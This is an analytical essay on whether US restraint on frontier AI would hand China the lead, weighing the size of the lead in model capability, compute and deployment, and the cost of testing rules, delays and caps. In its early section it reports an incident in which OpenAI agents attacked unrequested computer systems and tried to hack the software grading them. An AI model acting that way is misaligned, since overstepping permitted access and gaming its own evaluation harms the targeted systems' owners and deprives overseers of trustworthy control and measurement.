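# Would US restraint on AI hand China the lead? The argument premise by premise

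## The argument and its four premises

One of the most common objections to regulating AI in the United States is that slowing it down there would hand China the lead. People often shorten this to "if we don't build it, they will". They use it against every degree of restraint, from a duty to test a product to a complete halt. Restraint here means any US measure that, for the sake of safety, slows American AI developers or raises their costs. On this view, Chinese developers would carry on and come out ahead, and the harm would outweigh any safety gained.

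The dispute mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. A handful of American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are close behind. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Training takes compute, the computing power used to build and run AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient" for frontier models.

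"Lead" is a looser word. It can mean better models, more compute, or wider deployment, which is how widely businesses, armies and the public use a country's systems. A country can be ahead on one of these and behind on another. Analysts usually measure the gap between models in months and give the gap in compute as a ratio.

### The dispute in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement: AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, which had made progress much faster since roughly the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software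 that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt, but the incident was a mild case of a danger researchers call loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends their developers did not choose and the developers cannot reliably stop them.

Amodei's remedy was pacing, which means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

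President Trump replied the next day, when a reporter at his golf resort in Ireland asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He said America was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium on CNN the same day, arguing that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he repeated the argument and added that AI companies can regulate themselves (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

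The two camps agree on more than this exchange suggests. Johnson accepts the need for "some guardrails", and Amodei accepts the objection once a slowdown gets large enough. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's statement in the essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and reports his view that companies in democracies can slow only by as much as they are ahead. Amodei had also told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that the worry about China jumping ahead was correct. Even so, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, raised the objection against Amodei's own plan within days. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much to slow, for how long, and in which activities.

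Part of the objection is also about who decides. David Sacks, who designed the Trump administration's light-touch approach to AI, told the companies to slow down and stop pretending they needed anyone's permission, according to Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*, which relays the Washington Post. Johnson also did not object to companies slowing down by choice. This is hard to reconcile with the objection as they usually state it, because a slowdown that hands China the lead would do so whether Congress ordered it or the companies chose it. Sacks and Johnson could answer that a company can speed up again as soon as a Chinese rival closes in, while Congress may take months to repeal a law. That is a fair point about the form restraint should take, but it concedes that the US can slow down somewhat without losing the lead.

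### Earlier uses

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument from there. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The hearing followed a scandal over personal data and did not concern catastrophic risk from AI.

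By April 2023 the argument was being used against a pause in AI development. Elon Musk and other well-known technologists had called for one until people understood the risks better, and a Senate subcommittee asked three witnesses what they thought. Fox News reported their answers. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a company that sells software to the military, warned against "ceding our nascent advantage". Josh Lospinoso of the technology company Shift5 said that adversaries would simply continue. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, said it would be "close to impossible" to broker an international pause and check that other countries were keeping to it. But he still favoured regulation, and told the senators several times to require licences for new models.

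Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took much the same position a month later. He told the Senate that government intervention "will be critical" (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*), and he endorsed licensing for certain models. At a hearing two years later, senators asked him how such a process would affect America's chances in a global AI race, and he called prior government approval "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025). He now wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (transcript, Tech Policy Press). Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired that hearing, described a choice between entrepreneurial freedom and "command and control" policies (The Boston Globe, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*), a phrase broad enough to cover almost any rule.

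Opponents made the same argument against state bills. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to make AI companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. A later California bill, SB 53, required much less. The largest developers had to publish their safety protocols, and companies with annual revenue below $500 million were exempt. Amodei supported SB 53, and in a statement on Anthropic's site he mentioned hearing that state regulation could slow the industry and "hand China the lead".

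Transformer attributes much of this to commercial interest, while allowing that some who make the argument believe it. The publication also has a stake, which it discloses, because its main funder is a foundation that works on catastrophic risks. Neither side's motive is much evidence about whether the argument is true, since a company can profit from a true argument. It is more telling that the argument is used against such different proposals. Publishing a safety protocol and shutting down research cannot reduce America's lead by the same amount, so anyone who gives the same answer to both has not estimated the effect of each.

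### Four kinds of restraint

Most proposals for restraint fall into one of four kinds, though some packages, Amodei's included, combine several.

Testing and disclosure rules are the lightest form of restraint. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that AI safety advocates have asked large developers to write and publish a safety policy, not retaliate against whistleblowers, test whether a model can hack critical infrastructure or help create biological weapons, and tell the government if it can do either. He thinks this would cost very little compared with a training run. Amodei's embedded evaluators also belong in this category, at least while they only observe and report.

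With delayed release, a developer finishes a model but keeps it from customers until its safeguards are ready or a regulator approves it. The prior approval that Altman came to oppose would work this way. Delay reduces sales and slows deployment, but it doesn't have to slow research, because the company can keep using the finished model internally, including to build the next one.

A cap on research compute or on automated AI research would limit that internal work. A government, or the companies by agreement, would limit how much computing power a developer may use for experiments and training, or how far AI systems may run the research themselves. The "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" in Amodei's second step suggest a cap of this kind. So does one of his ideas for an international agreement, which *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes as a possible speed limit on recursive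 self-improvement. Pacing in the strict sense needs such a measure, because the other light measures leave the speed of research roughly unchanged.

A halt stops the training of new frontier models, for a fixed period or until developers meet some condition. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quotes Johnson urging Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium", by which he means a halt. Amodei has explicitly declined to ask for one, so refusing to halt does not answer him.

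### The argument written out

With the choice of measure left open, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The restraint would cut the US lead by enough to matter.
2. China would keep going and use the gap.
3. Being ahead at the critical time gives decisive advantage.
4. Chinese leadership would be worse than the racing risk that the restraint avoids.

Therefore the US should not adopt the restraint.

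Racing risk is the added chance of catastrophe, such as loss of control or war, that comes from developing AI at full competitive speed.

Premise 1 is true only if the measure slows American developers more than Chinese ones, and if the loss is large compared with the American lead, which press accounts in September 2026 put at some months in model capability and about ten to one in compute. People tend to forget that the measure can slow Chinese developers too. Chinese companies gain from following close behind because they train models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation), reuse methods that others have proved, and buy data later at lower prices. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) borrows an image from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a speedboat towing a water skier. When the boat slows, so does the skier. If that picture is even half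 right, a six-month American delay shortens the lead by less than six months.

Premise 2 requires Chinese developers to have the chips, money and people to keep advancing AI, and the will to do so while the Americans hold back. Transformer doubts that the will exists, at least in the government. China's broadest AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading applications through industry and never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. But the heads of several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI, and a country could take the lead without trying to win a race.

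Premise 3 depends on the words "critical" and "decisive". The critical time would be a period in which a modest head start turns into a large and lasting one. The usual reason for expecting such a period is recursive self-improvement, since a developer whose AI builds better AI might pull away from everyone else. The strongest reading of "decisive" is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to allow complete world domination. Amodei makes the narrower claim that Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies", and gives AI-driven drones as an example. Bauschard asks how a lead would become dominance, including which capability would matter, how large the gap would be, how long it would last, and who would manufacture the drones. A defender of the argument can weaken premise 3 to say only that being ahead is very useful. That version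 is easier to believe, but it lowers the stakes that premise 4 depends on.

"Winning" can also mean gaining the largest market share. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the 2025 hearing that the main factor in the race is whose technology the rest of the world adopts, according to Tech Policy Press, and Sacks has likewise spoken of a world that runs on American technology. Market share may well matter, and a long delay in releasing models could reduce America's. But a speaker who warns of military domination and offers only evidence about market share has not made a complete argument about either.

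Premise 4 is a comparison, so showing that Chinese leadership would be bad is not enough to establish it. Few people in the American debate would welcome Chinese leadership. The Conversation's article calls it an alarming setback but still judges an unregulated American industry to be the greater threat to the United States. Amodei's strongest point on the other side is that Chinese leadership would not remove the risk created by racing. Chinese projects, he writes, "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. If he is right, losing the lead could result in both Chinese leadership and an AI accident.

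The conclusion depends on all four premises. If restraint reduces the US lead only slightly, China has little opening to use. If China also slows down, or can't exploit the opening, it won't overtake the US. If being ahead isn't decisive, the US can fall behind and recover. If racing is the greater danger, falling behind is the better option. Rejecting a premise doesn't show that the restraint is a good idea, because a rule can be clumsy or expensive for reasons unrelated to China. Defenders of the argument also don't have to be certain of every premise. They can argue that each is likely enough, and the loss grave enough, to make restraint a bad gamble. They then have to estimate those odds and weigh them against the odds of a catastrophe from racing.

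### Why "they will build it anyway" is not enough

The slogan contains only premise 2. Even if China will certainly build a dangerous system whatever America does, it doesn't follow that America should build one too. If such a system would escape its makers wherever they built it, a second project would add a second chance of disaster, and getting there first would only make disaster come sooner. Similarly, a government doesn't gain a reason to open a leaky pathogen laboratory by learning that a rival has one, though it might have a reason if its laboratory could produce the vaccine. To get from "they will" to "we should", the argument also needs premises 3 and 4 to show that the outcome is better when America arrives first.

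People in China can make the same argument. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu writes that if he held up the work, other companies' models "would develop all the same", so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He is thinking more of companies and careers than of states, though he makes clear that he does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. When people on both sides reason like this, each side's decision to continue gives the other evidence for premise 2. Both sides' predictions may be correct, but they come true partly because both sides act on them. An agreement that changed what each side expected of the other could therefore change what each does.

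### What the argument leaves unstated

The numbered version rests on the unstated assumption that America would restrain itself alone. According to Astral Codex Ten, most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. It cites the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for "an international pause, enforced by a treaty" that China would also sign. Premise 2 cannot hold for conditional restraint, which binds America only while China verifiably does the same. Supporters of conditional restraint must instead answer Matheny's objection that verification is "close to impossible". Kumari reports that Amodei wants any agreement either to have strong verification or to be narrow enough that cheating would bring no existential military advantage.

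The argument also assumes that nothing else could protect the lead. Amodei lists several measures that might: tighter limits on sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against smuggling and remote access to data centres, and better security against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He believes they could widen the American lead over three to five years, in which case the US could use some of the gain for safety. Some who want America to win disagree. Transformer reports that the chip designer Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and that Sacks has argued it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. That position makes sense if winning means market share, but it fits badly with the view that a few months' lead in capability is too important to give up for testing.

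These two options also interfere with each other. In WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raises Beijing's obvious question of what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to compute. The harder the US works to protect its lead, the less reason China may see to sign any agreement.

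Finally, the argument assumes that the US would control what it builds. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control, then treating the same systems as obedient instruments of states when he discusses China. If Americans cannot control the systems they build, leading may mean only that the accident happens in America first. Even if the systems can be controlled, a company might control them instead of the country. Altman has named both loss of control and the concentration of power in one person or company as dangers. Defenders of the argument can reply that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones would be. That may be true, but developers need time to be careful, and advocates of restraint are asking for that time.

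## How far ahead the US is, and in what

Premise 1 is that restraint would cut the American lead by enough to matter, so testing it requires a rough idea of the lead's size. American models are some months ahead of Chinese ones. In compute, analysts put the US ahead by a factor of 3.5 to 31, depending on what they count. There is no agreed measure of deployment, and China may already be level with the US there.

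### Model capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has the longest record. It gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it calculates how long the US has had a better model than China's best to date, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the 14-month-old GPT-4.

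Epoch's data run to December 2025. By then, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the US lead was about eight months by Epoch's method. The scores of individual models are rough. Epoch scores Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models in the data, at 145.3 points, with an uncertainty range of 139.8 to 153.2. The top of that range is above the score of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December.

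In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from exam design that assigns each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, with the chance of success depending only on the difference between the two. It fitted these scores to results from five equally weighted domains, then checked when American models had reached V4 Pro's ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an ability score of 1,260 and V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

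In DeepSeek's own results, its model matched American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between these results and CAISI's. DeepSeek picked the benchmarks it reported, while CAISI committed to its list in advance and included private tests, which developers are much less likely to have trained on. DeepSeek's model scored within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, but on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

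Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggested a smaller gap. The Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. On cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. China may have been catching up, but a two-month change in the gap is small for measurements this noisy. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, no better than DeepSeek's model.

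The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has estimated a similar range. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it put open models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Nearly all the leading Chinese models in Epoch's data are open, so the figure is a reasonable proxy for China's lag.

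Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in what models can do. In July the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, the best American models were able to run code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. But Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, which until recently only a few American models could do.

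Press coverage of the same model gave a very different impression. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also ranked third in the world on a general index in July. By September it had fallen to ninth as newer American models overtook it, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A Chinese model released between two American ones will look closer to the frontier at launch than it does after the next American release.

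Percentage gaps also mislead because they can't be turned into months without knowing how fast scores on the test rise. Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the best Chinese model trailed by just 3% on a benchmark called LiveBench (81.1 to 83.4), down from about 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. Scores rise slowly once most models do well. CAISI's mathematics tests showed almost no gap for this reason, while PortBench showed a large one.

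All the figures in months measure how long ago the US was where China is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, distinguishes this from the time China will need to reach where the US is now. Premise 1 depends on the second measure, because it concerns what would happen if the US slowed down. The two are equal only if China makes the same progress at the speed the US did. China might take longer because it has fewer chips, or less time because the US has already shown how to do it. Estimating the second measure requires a forecast, so most analysts report the first and treat it as the lead.

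Dating models by their public release probably makes the lead look too small. American developers often keep their best models internal for months, while there is evidence that Chinese developers rush theirs out. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's seven to allow for this, though it presents the addition as a personal estimate. A comparison of public releases also leaves out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company gave to selected partners in April 2026 but did not release generally. Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench, about twice as much as either Chinese model.

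Seven to nine months is therefore a fair summary of the general US lead through most of 2026, with perhaps four to seven months on cyber tasks. The general lead may be growing. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the US tightened export controls and cracked down on distillation.

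### Compute

Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, argues in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that the real American lead is in compute, and that analysts who watch model rankings are looking at the wrong measure. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can still gather enough for one good model. It then has less left for experiments, for supporting several strong companies, and for running the finished model. Heim compares this to a manufacturer with fewer production lines, which can still make a flagship product but can't make as many.

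Heim expected China to match American models during 2025, but it did not do so on Epoch's index. His argument doesn't depend on that forecast, since he was explaining why a Chinese model that caught up would matter less than people feared.

Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought agrees that compute is the more important lead. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026), Parrack puts the compute lead at several years and the research lead at a few months. The published ratios vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Two of those below come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, as cited by other writers. The others include figures from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that sets out two futures for the competition with China.

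| Source | US to China | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | 6.4 to 1 (77% against 12%) | Each country's total compute capacity |
| Parrack | about 9 to 1 | Each country's AI compute |
| Anthropic, citing another study | about 11 to 1 | The US and China's AI sector, if the US tightens access |
| ChinaTalk, citing IFP | about 16 to 1 | Top US laboratories and Chinese ones, including chips rented abroad |
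| Parrack | about 3.5 to 1 | One leading US laboratory and a Chinese counterpart |
| Astral Codex Ten, citing IFP | 31 to 1, or 10 to 1 with smuggling | Compute each country was due to add in 2026 |
| Anthropic | 25 to 1 in 2026, 50 to 1 in 2027 | Nvidia's output and Huawei's |

The first ratio comes from dividing one of Heim's percentages by the other. He rounds the advantage up to "roughly 10 times" in his text, an example of how loosely people use these numbers.

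Some of the figures count the chips a country has, while others, such as Anthropic's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, count the chips it is adding or making. Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, was on course to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If those forecasts hold, China's domestic chip supply is falling further behind. But they are a poor guide to how much compute Chinese developers have today, because many of those developers' chips come from elsewhere. Heim describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million chip dies for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of export rules. Those dies gave China the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100s, a leading American chip of 2023.

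Rented chips cause a similar difficulty. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This is legal because US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. These chips are included in China's total only if chips are counted by user rather than by location. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close the loophole, but the Senate had not passed it by May. Selling advanced chips to China, by contrast, would shrink the American advantage to about 2 to 1, according to an IFP estimate reported by Scott Alexander.

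The two figures that compare laboratories are the hardest to reconcile. Parrack gives a leading American laboratory 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, while IFP gives top American laboratories 16 times as much as Chinese ones. IFP's ratio, as ChinaTalk reports it, may compare the total compute of two groups. If the American group is larger or its members are closer in size, the ratio between totals would be higher than the ratio between any two rivals. That may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The choice between the two figures matters a good deal because a single company usually trains each frontier model, using only the compute it owns or rents.

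### From compute to months

A ratio of chips and a lead in months are different units, but one can be turned into the other roughly. ChinaTalk reports IFP's estimate that a compute advantage of 16 to 1 should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. If the relation is logarithmic, every doubling of the advantage adds the same number of months:

lead in months = m × log₂(compute ratio)

A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so m, the number of months each doubling is worth, is 13/4, or 3.25. Alexander's rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage, or about 3.3 doublings, is worth one to two years puts m between 3.6 and 7.2 months.

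A logarithm fits if effective compute at the frontier, meaning the leader's chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows exponentially. Suppose it doubles every m months. A follower with the same methods and half the chips is then always m months behind, and one with a quarter of the chips is 2m months behind. Each doubling of the chip advantage therefore adds a lead equal to the doubling time of effective compute. A value of 3.25 months implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, while Alexander's range implies three- to tenfold growth. Their disagreement about how many months of lead extra chips provide is therefore also about how fast AI has been advancing.

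According to ChinaTalk, IFP looked at how capabilities have historically scaled with compute. ChinaTalk also notes that each step up in capability requires multiplying the compute used. Both points are consistent with the formula but don't prove it. The 3.25 months is inferred from a single pair of numbers, which isn't enough to establish the shape of the curve, so the figure is safest to use for ratios close to 16.

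The formula gives these leads for the main ratios in the table:

| Compute ratio | At 3.25 months per doubling | At Alexander's 3.6 to 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | 6 months | 7 to 13 months |
| 9 to 1 | 10 months | 11 to 23 months |
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 14 to 29 months |

The observed lead of seven to nine months is much shorter than the formula predicts from a compute ratio of 16 to 1. The usual explanation is drafting, the follower's gain from trailing close behind, and the size of that gain largely determines how much the US would give up through restraint. But if 3.5 to 1 is the right ratio, the formula predicts a lead of about six months, which leaves little or no shortfall for drafting to explain. Estimating the effect of drafting by subtracting the observed lead from the predicted one therefore requires knowing the compute ratio first.

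The conversion assumes, among other things, that both sides have equally good methods. A follower that had to discover everything itself would be further behind than its shortage of chips alone would put it, so it matters how fast ideas spread. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

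Comparing total compute assumes that developers divide it in similar ways. An American company with hundreds of millions of customers has to use much of its compute to serve them. A Chinese rival that used a larger share for research would be closer to the American company in research compute than in total compute.

The pace of progress may also change. If AI systems speed up AI research and the doubling time halves, an advantage of 16 to 1 amounts to a lead of six and a half months instead of 13, because each month contains twice as much progress. A lead measured in months can therefore shrink while the US stays just as far ahead in capability, and comparing a seven-month lead in 2024 with one in 2026 may be a mistake.

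Finally, the formula predicts a steady gap for a steady ratio, but some analysts expect the gap to grow. Parrack estimates that an advantage of 3.5 to 1 might make research about 1.9 times faster, since extra experiments and AI researchers help less than proportionally. A developer that stays that much faster pulls further ahead every month. CNAS, a Washington think tank, likewise predicted in 2025 that the capability gap "should widen" if technical trends held and export controls increasingly hindered China. Epoch's record through 2025 shows no steady widening. Drafting may have hidden it, or AI may not yet have done enough of the research for the effect to appear.

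### Deployment

China's claim to parity with the United States is strongest in applications of AI. Alexander thinks China is most likely to dominate there, especially in applications that involve hardware. It is already ahead of the United States in most advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure, and its government can more easily override objections about lost jobs or intellectual property. In his example, a slightly worse Chinese model that runs factories and flies drones could be worth more than a better American one that answers questions from a data centre.

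Chinese policy also emphasizes adoption. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan lists manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, education and government services among the sectors in which Beijing wants to use AI. JPMorganChase says China is betting that adoption, scale and links to physical systems will matter more than the most refined models. According to Anthropic, China's armed forces have deployed DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

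Low prices help Chinese models spread. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Companies and governments can also run open models on their own machines without depending on a foreign supplier. According to the Bloomberg Intelligence report, Chinese developers are closing the gap in user numbers, but a price war could keep the Chinese industry unprofitable until 2030, which could limit how long companies can keep selling so cheaply.

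Most of this evidence concerns plans or strengths in related industries, not how much work AI does in China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, examines six popular reasons for thinking that China is catching up or winning. Qian finds many of them ill-informed because they rest on treating "ambitions as achievements" or a few examples as typical. A government target for AI in factories is evidence that Beijing wants deployment, but much weaker evidence that it has happened. Anthropic also says that businesses have been slower to adopt open Chinese models than closed frontier ones.

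Compute also limits deployment, because running a model takes chips. Heim pictures AI systems as virtual employees and argues that with ten times the compute, the US can employ ten times as many. Parrack goes further, arguing that if China used half its compute for research and the US matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much left for everything else as China. This assumes that the American companies together match China's research compute. If four of them each matched it separately, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

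These are upper limits on how much AI a country could run, and a country can leave its capacity idle or use it badly. Chips also matter less for some uses, such as inspecting parts on an assembly line, which a small model can do with little compute. China could therefore have AI in more of its factories while the US runs far more AI overall.

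## How much of the lead each kind of restraint would cost

Premise 1 depends on how large a loss of lead would matter, which nobody has settled. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the US should get further ahead first so that it could pace more comfortably. When Qian asked how far would be enough, none had a clear answer. A loss can be roughly judged against the size of the lead, which was seven to nine months in general model capability for most of 2026. A measure that shortens the lead by a few days would barely change it, while one that shortens it by six months would remove most of it.

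### Testing and disclosure rules

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander estimates the cost of the lightest rules. He guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company such as OpenAI to do the same work and expects GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1% to the training cost. People he asked at AI companies thought that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1%. He adds another 1% for the outside audits and location-reporting chips that he expects safety advocates to ask for next.

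On these figures, an American developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large under the rules. If each doubling of the compute advantage adds 3.25 to 7.2 months to the lead, the rules shorten it by three to six days.

The estimate is weakest on delay. A rule that holds back a finished model for a month shortens the public lead by a month, however little money the company spends in the meantime, and a percentage of training cost doesn't capture that. The evidence is also weak, consisting of some informal conversations and guesses about two budgets. The result also depends on a very large training cost. If GPT-6 cost $2.5 billion, the same $25 million would be 1% before any allowance for staff and delay, and the tenfold allowance that Alexander's contacts suggested would make it 10%.

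Alexander considers the possibility that his cost estimate is ten times too low. Even then, a 10% increase in training costs would shorten the lead by only two weeks to a month. But if ten such measures each added 10%, training would cost twice as much and the US would lose a whole doubling, or 3.25 to 7.2 months. Enough rules together could therefore matter, even if each adds little to the cost.

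He doubts that the light rules would shrink the lead. California's SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect their model weights, which should make Chinese theft harder, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. He is more worried about rules for the people who use AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess the effects every year. Some of them might decide not to use AI, which would reduce US deployment, the area where China is strongest, and compute ratios would not reflect that loss.

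### What China gains by following

The other kinds of restraint are harder to price because they also affect drafting.

The leader in AI has to pay for work that a follower can largely skip. American developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model experiments until it finds a way to achieve a goal, such as solving a hard mathematics problem. According to the Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms use more than half of their compute for methods of this kind, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Once the leader sells access to the finished model, a follower can collect a large number of its answers and train its own model to imitate them. This is called distillation, and it lets the follower skip much of the experimenting. The leader can't do the same because there is no better model to copy.

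Followers gain in other ways too. In ChinaTalk's example of two otherwise identical companies, the one that waited a few months could buy the same training data and practice tasks for a tenth of the price and spend the savings on something else. Followers also read published research, hire people who know how the leaders did things, and sometimes steal. Each new American release gives them more to learn from.

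The copying has grown quickly. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, described Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. Hindustan Times reports that by September, Anthropic had attributed more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese firms. Anthropic has an interest in these numbers, since it wants Congress to outlaw the practice. The numbers also don't measure how much the copying improved the Chinese developers' models.

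There is less evidence on how much a rival gains by imitating a frontier developer's model. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its own most powerful one, the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Imitation clearly helped, but a small model learning from a much larger one at the same company is very different from a frontier developer learning from a rival, and a gain on one test can't be converted into months of lead.

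The best-known estimate in months comes from the Institute for Progress, as reported by ChinaTalk. Using DeepSeek's experiments and the little other evidence available, the institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months that China's chip shortage should put it behind. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a transcript from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that wants AI development to be safer, likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That matches the conversion rate of 3.25 months per doubling, since four times the chips is two doublings. Saif Khan gave Hindustan Times a similar estimate, that the gap could almost double without distillation. He has also written for the Institute for Progress, so this may not be independent support.

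ChinaTalk suspects the full value of drafting is somewhat higher, because the 6.5-month estimate covers only distillation. The value could also be much lower, because the estimate assumes the 16-to-1 ratio. If Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 is used instead, almost nothing is left for drafting to explain.

Another possible explanation for the small gap is that Chinese researchers get more out of each chip. Epoch AI notes that better methods narrow a compute gap only if they help the company with fewer chips more than the one with many. If both adopt the same method, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that methods do spread, because companies in both countries constantly learn from each other's models and papers and hire each other's staff, so a Chinese discovery soon helps the Americans too. This makes superior Chinese efficiency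 a doubtful explanation, though it doesn't establish how much distillation contributes.

If drafting does matter a lot, it also limits what a follower can do. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares China's position to that of the Soviet Union, which copied American microchips one for one and stayed behind. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, and reportedly said that distillation could keep closing the gap but could hardly take the company past the leader. *America First*, an essay on whether the US could pace by itself, argues that Chinese developers would not overtake a slower America because they depend on copying it. But a company that has copied its way to within a few months of the frontier can then change its methods, and Epoch AI observes that catching up makes it easier to leapfrog later. ByteDance is already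 trying to do without copying, though this means falling behind for now.

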